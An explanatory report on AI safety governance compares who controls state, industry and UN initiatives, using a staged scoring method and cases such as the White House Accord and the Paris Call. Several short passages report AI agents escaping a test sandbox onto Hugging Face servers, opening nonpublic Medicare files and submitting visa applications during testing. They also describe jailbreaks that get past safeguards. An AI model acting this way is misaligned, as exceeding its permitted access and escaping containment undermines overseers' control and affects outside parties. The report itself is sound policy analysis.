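# Comparing state-led, industry-led and international-body initiatives on AI safety

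## What these initiatives are and who can control them

An AI safety initiative is a named arrangement for making advanced artificial intelligence safer. It may be a pledge, a law, an institute, a treaty, a forum or a scheme for reporting accidents. Some were started by governments, some by AI companies and others by international organisations such as the United Nations (UN). Political interest has grown fast. According to figures that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, gave in Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, three countries mentioned AI in their speeches to the UN General Assembly in 2017, close to 50 did in 2025, and 135 did in September 2026.

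One way to compare these initiatives is by who controls them. Control is the power to decide what participants must do, who checks on them and what happens if they break the rules. The organization named as an initiative's leader is not a reliable sign of who has this power.

### What makes an initiative international

An initiative may be international because of its members. In September 2026, for example, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. An initiative may also be international because of its reach. The European Union's AI Act is a regional law, but an American developer that sells a model in Europe has to follow it. Finally, an initiative's subject may cross borders even though its members and rules are domestic, as when a single company decides who may use a model that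 is good at breaking into computers.

The word "multilateral" is narrower than this. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) takes its definition from the political scientist John Ruggie, which requires three or more states to coordinate under general principles of conduct, so a channel between the US and China does not qualify. "Global governance" is broader. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for regulatory processes beyond the nation-state, including regional ones, and counts companies among the actors.

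Tallberg and colleagues give two reasons why AI attracts rules at this level: its harms cross borders, and the firms that build it operate in many jurisdictions. They also see a risk of a race to the bottom, in which the state with the fewest rules gains an advantage. Much of this was a forecast in 2023. By September 2026, the Australian prime minister had confirmed that an AI agent (a program that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps) from the American company OpenAI had opened nonpublic files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A government review found no access to sensitive personal data, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

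### Which risks count as safety

Safety initiatives, in the sense used here, deal with two risks, misuse and loss of control. The UN's scientific panel on AI named the same two risks in June 2026, when it warned of catastrophic harm from AI "either on its own or due to malicious users" (quoted in UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*). Much of AI governance deals with other issues, such as bias, privacy, jobs and energy use. A Council of Europe inventory cited by Tallberg and colleagues listed 154 initiatives by national authorities and 166 by international organisations between 2015 and 2021, but it covered AI rules of every kind.

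Misuse is the use of a model to do harm that would otherwise take more skill, time or help. The usual examples are cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The Paris Call, which governments and AI companies signed in November 2026, adds nuclear and radiological threats (ABC Color, *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas*, 2026). Misuse is hard to regulate because the same ability is often both useful and dangerous. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AI that predicts how proteins fold, which speeds up the search for drugs but could also help someone develop a bioweapon.

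Loss of control means that a system acts outside the limits people set for it and they cannot easily stop or correct it. During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the closed test environment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Biometric Update reported that the UN panel called this one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of a path to losing human control.

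Gill thinks this focus is too narrow. He told Goldberg that risks arise wherever people deploy AI without safeguards, accountability or an understanding of local conditions, and that the strongest models from a few laboratories are only part of the problem. That is a fair description for a country that buys its AI rather than building it. But a comparison needs arrangements with roughly the same aim, and governments, companies and the UN have all set up arrangements to address misuse and loss of control.

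### Three kinds of controller

States can compel AI companies to act. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that someone had found a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. No rival company or UN body could have given that order. But a state can have this power without clearly understanding what it is acting on. Biometric Update noted that the episode raised questions about the evidence behind the restriction and how anyone could review it.

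If anyone has a clear view of an AI model, it is the company that developed it. The developer holds the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), its training records, and versions that nobody outside has used. Problems can begin before release. The 2026 incidents with OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems all happened during testing, when outsiders learn of a problem only if the developer tells them or it harms them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is an example of an initiative that a company controls. Anthropic verifies who its users are before giving them access to advanced cyber capabilities, monitors what they do and can withdraw access. OpenAI runs a similar programme, and each company sets its own criteria for trusted users.

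Even developers have only a partial view of their own models. Kerry and colleagues quote an early 2025 report in which an expert panel convened by the British government concluded that developers "still understand little about how their general-purpose AI models operate".

International bodies can represent many countries, including those without a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models at or near the most capable level of the time. Kerry and colleagues observe that through the end of 2024, only a few nations and large technology companies had the money and data to build such models. Other countries are still affected by these models, and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, includes them in discussions.

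Kerry and colleagues point out that an AI body has less common ground when its membership reaches beyond allies. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, 61 countries, including China, signed a declaration on AI, but the United States and Britain did not, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. Critics of the UN add that it acts only after its members agree. In Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation accepted that this criticism is common but considered AI a partial exception, since UN discussions of autonomous weapons go back to 2013. A UN body can start a discussion early on its own, but it needs its members' agreement to turn that discussion into an obligation. Goldberg's interview also covers a recent setback in the talks on a binding treaty about autonomous weapons.

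Natorski argues that states have more control over these initiatives than companies or international bodies do. Companies and civil society may take part, but states make the decisive choices when an international forum sets its agenda, negotiates a text and carries it out. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said nearly the opposite in November 2026. Power is moving "from States, from governing institutions to a small number of companies and persons", he said, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported. Both are probably right, because Natorski studied international forums and the soft-law texts they produced up to mid-2025, while Guterres was talking about control of the technology. A government can get the wording it wants in a text and still depend on a company to find out what a model can do.

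### Why labels mislead

On the evening of 9 November 2026, the French presidency published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. The next day, the Dutch government published the same declaration as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Its heading, "Diplomatic statement", suggests an agreement among states, so a reader who saw only the Dutch page could easily misjudge who controls the initiative.

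A head of government may also sign an agreement and leave companies to run it. President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explained that the agreement leaves the companies to work out the standards and names no government auditor.

The names of international bodies' initiatives tend to suggest more authority than the initiatives have. At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, in November 2026, Guterres called for a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". Gill had described the proposal beforehand as neither a treaty nor a regulation, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, and Guterres could only ask member states to begin discussing it. Four days earlier, Trump had spoken out against global rules that might constrain AI, as EconoTimes'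 *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. Without the United States, where several of the leading developers are based, a UN framework would leave out much of what it is meant to cover.

Even the organisations called AI safety institutes differ in type. An Atlantic Council essay of July 2026 notes that some are government bodies, others are independent research organisations, and others are partnerships between universities or companies and the state.

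### Four questions to ask of any initiative

To understand an initiative beyond its label, we can ask four questions, always in the same order: who takes part, what they must do, who checks that they do it, and what happens after a breach. The Paris Call illustrates how to apply these questions.

Around 50 people attended the meeting that produced it, including the leaders of eight countries, the US Treasury secretary and executives from seven companies, but attending did not count as signing. Two weeks later, President Macron of France said that 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders had signed, so the answer to the first question also depends on the date.

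ABC Color's account lists the commitments by role. Developers promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, build ways to interrupt them, and strengthen internal oversight. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, and they plan confidential channels for whistleblowers. All of them are to develop a common evaluation framework and publish the non-sensitive results in a shared repository.

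The independent experts therefore check the models. Checking the signatories is a separate task, because testing a model for dangerous abilities does not show whether a ministry has opened its whistleblower channel.

The Call offers little detail on the last question. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French presidency's communiqué gave neither a timetable nor any sanctions, and the French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks enforcement power. Macron has since argued that companies should have to agree to its principles before they get access to markets. If a government wrote that condition into law, the power over breaches would pass to the state without any change to the Call's text.

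### Compliance and effect

Compliance means that participants do what the initiative requires. Effect is the difference the initiative makes, compared with what would have happened without it.

A developer can keep the promise to build mechanisms for interrupting a model without the Call having any effect on this point. If it already had such a switch before the Paris meeting, it complies in full on the day it signs. Another developer might have had no switch and built one for two of its three models only because it signed. That developer has broken its promise, even though the Call changed what it did.

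An inspector can use documents and tests to establish compliance with an initiative. Measuring the initiative's effect is much harder because it requires estimating what would have happened without it. Even if the initiative changes conduct, it may not improve safety. For example, a new shutdown switch protects people only if it works after an agent has escaped onto someone else's servers.

### Timeline, 2016 to December 2026

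- September 2016: Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft found the Partnership on AI, a non-profit forum on good practice.
- 2019: The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, agrees its Principles on Artificial Intelligence.
- 2021: UNESCO adopts a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI; Tallberg and colleagues class it, like the OECD's text, as covering AI in general.
- July 2023: Seven American companies make voluntary commitments at the White House, and four developers found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.
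- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, where governments agree the Bletchley Declaration.
- May 2024: Companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.
- August 2024: The EU AI Act enters into force.
- September 2024: The Council of Europe opens a binding AI convention for signature, and the UN General Assembly adopts the Global Digital Compact.
- February 2025: The Paris AI Action Summit ends without American or British signatures.
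- September 2025: The UN launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
- February 2026: India hosts the next summit, where Guterres presents the UN's 40-member scientific panel, as Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026) records.
- June 2026: Trump orders a voluntary process for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).
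- July 2026: The Global Dialogue holds its first meeting, in Geneva.
- September 2026: The United States and China agree on an incident channel; days later Trump and six executives sign the White House Accord.
- October 2026: Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, Crowell & Moring report.
- 9 November 2026: Governments and companies sign the Paris Call.
- 19 November 2026: Xi urges Trump to help keep AI under human control, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports from Shenzhen.
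- 23 November 2026: The UN and Barbados hold the Bridgetown summit, which WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) covers.
- 3 December 2026: US officials and the Accord's signatories set dates for hiring auditors and for board reviews, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).
- 4 December 2026: King Charles III and AI companies present principles for responsible development, reports Associated Press' *King Charles III and Tech Leaders Unveil Principles* (2026).
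- 15 December 2026: The date for an informal General Assembly meeting on responsible AI, according to Biometric Update.

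## How to measure who controls an initiative

Since labels can mislead, an analyst needs another way to sort initiatives. Researchers have published several schemes, mostly to map a fast-growing field rather than to find out who decides, who checks and who can punish. These schemes are still the place to begin, because each covers something the others miss.

### Published ways of sorting initiatives

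Schmitt's 2022 scheme, as Natorski summarises it, sorts initiatives into a two-by-two matrix by whether states or other actors lead them and whether they work within an existing institution or set up a new one. The matrix is quick to use and shows whether governments are adapting existing institutions, such as the G7 group of rich democracies, or building new ones for AI.

The matrix is less helpful for comparing controllers, because its "other actors" include both the staff of international organisations and private companies. It would put the UN secretariat and OpenAI on the same side. It also fits badly when an initiative moves from one body to another. The Global Partnership on AI, a body for research and advice on AI policy, began as a Canadian and French proposal within the G7. It became a separate organisation in 2020, with 15 founding members, and the OECD hosts it. An analyst could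 defend placing it in any of three of the matrix's four boxes.

Butcher and Beridze (2019) sorted early initiatives by how much various groups took part, including the private sector, the public sector, research institutions and the UN. This separates the UN from companies, but it measures participation rather than control. A company can comment on every draft of a law, for example, and legislators may still ignore every comment.

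Tallberg and colleagues classify initiatives by five contrasts: whether they cover AI in general or one area of use, concentrate authority or spread it, are soft law (promises without legal force) or hard law, come from public or private actors, and deal with military or civilian AI. Each initiative is classified on all five rather than put in a single category. Some of these contrasts are relevant to control, but only indirectly. An analyst still has to find out who holds the concentrated authority, or who would impose any legal consequences for breaching hard law.

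Veale, Matus and Gorwa (2023) sort by instrument, using six "modalities" that Natorski lists as ethical codes and councils, industry self-governance, contracts and licensing, standards, international agreements, and domestic regulations that reach beyond the country's borders. This scheme captures arrangements that do not look like governance. For example, Anthropic governs through contracts and licensing when it decides who may use its strongest cyber capabilities, which a list of treaties and pledges would omit. The scheme's weakness is that different controllers can use the same instrument. A standard may come from a ministry, a group of companies or an international committee, and the category of ethical codes explicitly includes both public and private ones.

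Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal come closest to measuring control. Their 2009 "governance triangle" covers schemes that set standards for business on matters such as labour and the environment. Its corners are the state, the firm and the non-governmental organisation (NGO), and they place each scheme according to how much of the governing each of the three does. A code that one company writes for itself goes in the firm corner, and a scheme that a government and an industry run together goes between the state and firm corners. Each position in the triangle corresponds to three shares of the governing that add up to one.

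The triangle has no corner for international bodies. Work by UN staff has to go near the state corner, which assumes that member states fully control the UN, but whether they do is one of the things an analyst wants to find out. For AI safety, we need at least four categories of controller: states, companies, international bodies, and others such as NGOs and university laboratories.

A single point also doesn't show which jobs a government does. A government that writes all the rules but does none of the checking could be placed at the same point as one that does half of each.

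### The five stages of control

Abbott and Snidal deal with this problem by dividing regulation into five stages. Setting the agenda means deciding that a problem needs an initiative and what the initiative will cover. Writing the rules, which they call negotiation, means settling what participants must do. Carrying out the rules means doing what they require, for instance building a detection system into a training run. Monitoring means checking whether participants have done so, and enforcing means deciding what happens to those that have not.

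They separate the stages because each one needs different strengths. They name independence, representativeness, expertise and the capacity to operate, and they think no type of actor has all four. AI developers fit this argument because they have the expertise and staff to monitor their own models every day, but they lack independence.

The stages also help in assessing claims about who is in charge. Natorski argues that states are, but his argument covers only the first three stages. His conclusion would hold even if states led in those three and had no say over what follows a breach.

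Control over how the rules are carried out is measured by how much choice the rules leave to developers. Developers nearly always do the work, because only they can change how they train a model. If doing the work counted as control, industry would get the full score at this stage for every initiative, including a criminal law. Anthropic's engineers carried out the US government's order of June 2026 on foreign users, but the government had decided most of what they had to do and left Anthropic only the choice of method. By contrast, a rule that requires a company to have "robust" controls leaves nearly everything to the company.

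### Two further questions for international bodies

When the UN adopts a text on AI, either the UN itself or its member states may have made the decision. *Delegation and Pooling in International Organizations* (2015), by the political scientists Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks, splits the question of who decides in an international organisation into two parts.

Pooling is the extent to which members give up their separate vetoes and decide together. To judge it, an analyst asks whether a majority can outvote a member and whether the result then binds that member. The UN talks on autonomous weapons run by consensus, so a single government can block a text, and pooling is close to zero. In the General Assembly a majority can outvote any member, but a resolution on AI is a recommendation, so a government that loses the vote doesn't have to follow it. There is more pooling in the Security Council,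 where nine of the fifteen members can bind every country in the UN unless one of the five permanent members uses its veto.

Delegation is the extent to which members let staff, or another independent body, act without asking them each time. Guterres did not need a vote of the member states to make his call at the Bridgetown summit, so he had some power of his own over the agenda, though very little over the writing of the rules.

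This suggests that an international body should earn points at a stage only if a majority can bind a reluctant member (pooling) or the staff can act alone (delegation). Otherwise the points go to the states. If officials draft a text that every member can veto, a small share for the body seems fair, because the officials still influence what the members argue about. The score should record whether the points came from pooling or delegation, since pooling gives power to a majority of governments and delegation gives it to officials. A small country with few allies might welcome delegation but fear pooling.

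### A scoring procedure

An analyst can turn these judgements into numbers. The illustrative procedure here builds on Abbott and Snidal's stages and Hooghe and Marks's two questions, but none of them proposed it and nobody has validated it. The numbers make a judgement easier to inspect, but not more precise.

The analyst begins by fixing what the initiative is and on what date, since texts change and governments often announce several things in the same week. The next step is to choose a weight for each of the five stages before looking at the case. Then, at each stage, the analyst divides one point among the possible controllers and notes the evidence for each share. "Nobody" is on the list of controllers, and it receives whatever part of the point no one holds. The score of a controller is the weighted sum of its shares:

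C_a = Σ w_s·x_(s,a)

Here x_(s,a) is the share of the point that controller *a* holds at stage *s*, and w_s is the weight of that stage. The shares at each stage add up to 1 and the weights add up to 1, so the final scores, including the score for "nobody", also add up to 1.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is a good test case because a president announced it and companies have to carry it out. The one-page document's full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". President Trump signed it with six executives. The Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Others attended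 the meeting but did not sign, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos.

The companies agreed to four "layers of controls and audits". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduced much of the wording:

- **Internal controls.** Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that its models do not hack into systems or use them in unintended ways.
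- **An internal team.** This team checks that the controls are working and that someone fixes any problems.
- **An outside check.** An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the controls, receive reports from the team and the auditor, and see that the company fixes the problems they find.

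The signatories will also meet to set standards and best practices, which the law firm Crowell & Moring notes may raise antitrust concerns. In the firm's reading, the six signatories claim in the text to speak for everyone who trains or deploys frontier models, a far larger group.

The accord has no penalties and nobody can enforce it in court, although Hindustan Times reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". The text leaves open whether its steps should later become law. President Biden also took a voluntary approach with AI companies in 2023.

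The September text contained no deadlines that anyone reported. On 3 December, members of the government's AI task force met the signatories and agreed on some. By 31 December 2026, according to CNA, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet by the same day to review its compliance with the accord. (The White House's list of companies had SpaceX where the September reports had xAI.)

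Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". It does in one respect, since outsiders can now see whether a company is late. But the order of the dates is odd, because a company that hires its auditor on 31 December may have no minimum standards for the auditor to check against until a month later. The board's review is also new. The September layers were about whether a company's controls work, and in December the companies also gave their own directors the job of checking whether the company had kept the accord.

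### Scoring the accord

Someone who had read only the headlines might give the state 0.7 for setting the accord's agenda and industry 0.3, because the White House hosted the event. The two would split the point for writing the rules equally, because the president and the companies all signed the text. Industry would get the full point for carrying out the rules and 0.9 for monitoring, with the other 0.1 going to the state because its task force follows progress. Neither would get any points for enforcement, because nobody controls it.

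With all five weights set to 0.2, the state's score is (0.7 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.1 + 0) × 0.2 = 0.26. Industry's score is (0.3 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.9 + 0) × 0.2 = 0.54, and the score for "nobody" is 0.20.

Reports on the accord's origin make the first two rows hard to defend. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Meta chief executive began thinking about what became the accord at a White House state dinner for President Xi of China a week earlier. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) says that Zuckerberg pitched the idea at the dinner and then drafted the text. This evidence is not strong, because Gold relied on a person familiar with the matter and Stan repeated others' reporting, so both articles may depend on the same few people.

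However, the case for changing the second row does not depend on them. Even if White House staff wrote every word, the text leaves the companies to set the standards that will define "robust". A score of 0.2 for the state seems more reasonable. It is above zero because the president could have refused to sign and officials helped to set the December dates.

A score of 0.4 for the agenda may be about right. The fact that an executive had the idea doesn't justify a zero, because someone drafting a text for a president to sign will leave out what the president would reject and may include what he would otherwise demand. Natorski similarly writes that cooperation on AI develops "in the shadow of the state's hierarchical authority". Such influence leaves few traces in documents, so the score in this row is tentative.

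The monitoring scores stay the same. Business Standard reports that the accord sets no single method of testing and that each company hires its own auditor. New California laws create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. If signatories had to choose from state-approved auditors, some of industry's 0.9 for monitoring would move to the state.

| Stage | State, first score | Industry, first score | State, revised | Industry, revised | Nobody |
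|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Writing the rules | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Carrying them out | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Monitoring | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Enforcing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total, equal weights** | **0.26** | **0.54** | **0.14** | **0.66** | **0.20** |

The revision cuts the state's score nearly in half. Industry has more than half the control in both versions, so an analyst who distrusts the reports about Zuckerberg can still call the accord industry-led.

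A second case shows that the procedure does not simply favour industry. In October 2026 the same task force told all AI companies to report and fix security incidents involving their models, after Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), citing an Axios story, reported that the task force called the duty a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but named no penalties. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described the directive as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the developers.

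Here the state deserves the full point for both the agenda and the rules. Companies get the full point for carrying out the rules because they do the fixing. The monitoring point should perhaps be split evenly, because the government receives the reports but depends on companies to notice incidents and send them. Nobody gets the enforcement point, again. With equal weights, the state scores 0.50 and industry 0.30, with 0.20 assigned to nobody.

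An analyst who treated the October demand as part of the accord would give the state too much credit for the accord. The procedure therefore starts by defining the initiative.

### Mistaking the announcer for the controller

The easiest mistake is to give the points to whoever announced the initiative. If an analyst gave the White House the full point for both the agenda and the rules and left the other rows unchanged, the state's score would rise to 0.42 and industry's would fall to 0.38. The accord would then be classified as state-led because of where it was signed.

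If an analyst's notes justify a party's share of control by saying that its leader spoke, hosted or signed, they record only its ceremonial role. Better evidence is who proposed the idea, who controlled the draft and who could have blocked it. One test is to replace every name in the text with "Party A" or "Party B" and have a second person score it. If the scores change a lot, the names strongly influenced the original scores.

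Refusals to join also help show who controls an initiative. Microsoft and Amazon sent representatives to the meeting but did not sign, so nothing in the accord applies to them. The White House could bring the companies to a meeting, but it either could not make them sign or did not try.

### Hiding an empty stage

Some analysts will want to drop enforcement from the sum because nobody holds it. The remaining four stages then have a weight of 0.25 each. The first scores become 0.325 for the state and 0.675 for industry, and the revised ones become 0.175 and 0.825. These scores correctly show how the parties divide the control that somebody has. But because they add up to 1, readers will assume they cover all control over the initiative. A law under which the state and industry shared the power to punish in the same proportions would get identical scores.

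One can test for this by adding up the named controllers' scores for an initiative that has no penalties. If the total is 1, the scorer has either left out a stage or scored a power that the initiative does not contain.

The accord makes board committees responsible for getting problems fixed. This seems closer to carrying out the rules than to enforcing them, because a committee that orders a repair does not penalize the company for breaking its word. Others might still call it enforcement by industry, so whether the enforcement stage is empty can be disputed.

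A better objection is that the state could enforce the accord through general law. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, is one of the task force's leaders, according to Crowell & Moring, and his agency can sue companies for deceiving consumers. It might sue a company that advertised its compliance with the accord and ignored it. But the agency has that power with or without the accord, so it belongs in a separate note on the law around the initiative. If an analyst counts it anyway and assigns all enforcement to the state, the revised scores become 0.34 for the state and 0.66 for industry. The order stays the same, but the table no longer shows the most important fact about the accord, which is that nobody is responsible for enforcing it.

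### Letting the weights decide

Equal weights look neutral, but they are a choice too. They make setting the agenda exactly as important as enforcing. A diplomat might think that agendas matter most, because what never reaches the table never becomes a rule. A lawyer might say that rules without enforcement are only advice. Here are the results if each of them gives a weight of 0.6 to the favoured stage and 0.1 to each of the others:

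| Weights | First scores: state / industry / nobody | Revised scores: state / industry / nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.26 / 0.54 / 0.20 | 0.14 / 0.66 / 0.20 |
| Agenda 0.6 | 0.48 / 0.42 / 0.10 | 0.27 / 0.63 / 0.10 |
| Enforcement 0.6 | 0.13 / 0.27 / 0.60 | 0.07 / 0.33 / 0.60 |

With the first scores, the diplomat finds that the state leads and the lawyer finds that nobody is in control, even though they agree on every fact. An analyst who chose the weights after seeing the shares could pick whichever answer was more convenient, so analysts have to choose the weights first and should write down their reasons.

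If one controller has at least as large a share as another at every stage, it cannot rank below the other under any set of weights. In the revised scores, industry has a larger share than the state at four stages and both have zero at the fifth, so changing the weights cannot put the state ahead.

In the first scores, the state leads industry on the agenda, so giving that stage enough weight can reverse the overall result. If the other four stages have equal weights, the state overtakes industry once the agenda's weight passes about 0.53. If every possible set of five weights is equally likely, the state beats industry in 2 out of 21 of them, or about 9.5 per cent. For more complicated cases, a computer can draw several thousand sets at random and count how often the result holds. A result that holds in nine draws out of ten is fairly robust. If it holds in only half of them, the analyst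 should publish the shares and leave out the total.

### Coders who disagree

Two careful people can score the same initiative differently. Usually only one person does the scoring, so these differences go unnoticed, and scores with decimals look more accurate than they are. Having at least two people score the same documents separately, before they discuss them, would reveal any disagreement.

Researchers who code texts often measure agreement between coders with Krippendorff's alpha. The formula is α = 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if the scores were paired at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Klaus Krippendorff usually advises relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between about 0.67 and 0.8.

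The two versions of the accord's scores can stand in for scores from two coders. The state's scores are 0.7, 0.5, 0, 0.1 and 0 in one version and 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0.1 and 0 in the other. The average squared difference between the paired scores (D_o) is 0.036. Across all possible pairs of the ten numbers it is about 0.124 (D_e), so alpha is about 0.71, which supports only a tentative conclusion. Five pairs are far too few for a stable figure, so a serious test would need the coders to score a few dozen initiatives.

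The source of the disagreement matters more. These two versions differ in the first two rows, partly because one coder had read about the drafting and the other had not. Giving both coders the same file would remove most of that difference. Some disagreements would remain because coders disagree about what control means. One may count the outside auditor as a separate controller and give it 0.3 of the monitoring, while another gives all of the monitoring to the company that hires the auditor. More evidence about the accord will not settle this. The coders need a written rule, for example that an auditor counts as a separate controller only if the company cannot choose it, dismiss it or keep its report from the public. Nothing reported about the accord so far suggests that its auditors would meet this test.

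## Industry-led initiatives and how they work

AI companies were running their own safety arrangements long before a president signed the White House Accord. Some are bodies that several companies join and fund, while others are policies that a single company writes for itself and can change.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in July 2023. By mid-2025 Amazon and Meta had joined them, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. The list did not include Elon Musk's xAI or any company based outside the United States. A new member has to show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, and that it is committed to safety. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year, so a company can trail the leader by several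 months and still qualify.

The members' most concrete undertaking is a March 2025 agreement to share information about dangers. According to the Frontier Model Forum's announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), and threats, such as a group trying to break into a model or manipulate it. It also covers "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help with biological weapons.

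The sharing is voluntary, so a member that finds a jailbreak that also works on a rival's model can apparently withhold it without breaking its commitments. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguished this kind of sharing, which can be informal, from incident reporting, which is a formal notification.

Members seem to use the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had shared every kind of information the agreement covers, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them improve their safeguards. The update doesn't give the number of warnings exchanged or flaws fixed, so outsiders cannot verify the claim from it. The Forum also planned to try sharing information with frontier developers that are not members.

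The Frontier Model Forum also publishes technical reports and issue briefs, and lists working groups on biology, cyber, nuclear risk, security and members' own safety frameworks. Its latest project is a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, open for comment until 21 December 2026. The Tom's Hardware article *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that raters give each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3: how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The first score limits the final rating, so a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new cannot rate highly just because it is easy to use.

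Members' fees fund the Forum, and a board of their representatives oversees it. Its published accounts of the sharing agreement mention no outside check and no penalty for a member that shares nothing.

### The Partnership on AI

*AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (Kulothungan, Mohan and Gupta, 2025) describes the Partnership on AI as a consortium that develops benchmarks and best practices. Its members include companies, universities, charities and media organisations. In 2023 it published voluntary guidance for developers on releasing large AI models safely.

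Nobody checks whether members of the Partnership on AI follow its guidance, and a member that ignores it faces no penalty. The pressure comes from the other members, who can complain or leave. The digital rights group Access Now left in 2020 because it had not found that the Partnership changed the attitude of its corporate members, but its departure did those companies little harm.

### A frontier safety framework, step by step

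A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer states which model capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when they appear. OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic published the earliest, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and applied it when releasing the model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

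The process starts with a capability threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds was a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's staff and outside experts then test the model by asking it for dangerous help. In some trials, they compare how well people plan an attack with and without the model. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models.

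The policy links each threshold to safeguards. For Opus 4, Anthropic applied a set called AI Safety Level 3, named after the safety levels of biology laboratories. It added filters that block weapons-related answers as the model writes them, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who also works for the company, decide whether the test results require stronger safeguards and whether the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic then publishes a summary of the tests and its reasoning. Outsiders can criticise the summary but cannot repeat most of the tests, because Anthropic withholds details that could help an attacker and keeps the unprotected model inside the company.

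Until February 2026, the policy also committed Anthropic to pausing development for as long as it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version is built on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the company's plans, and Risk Reports on its models.

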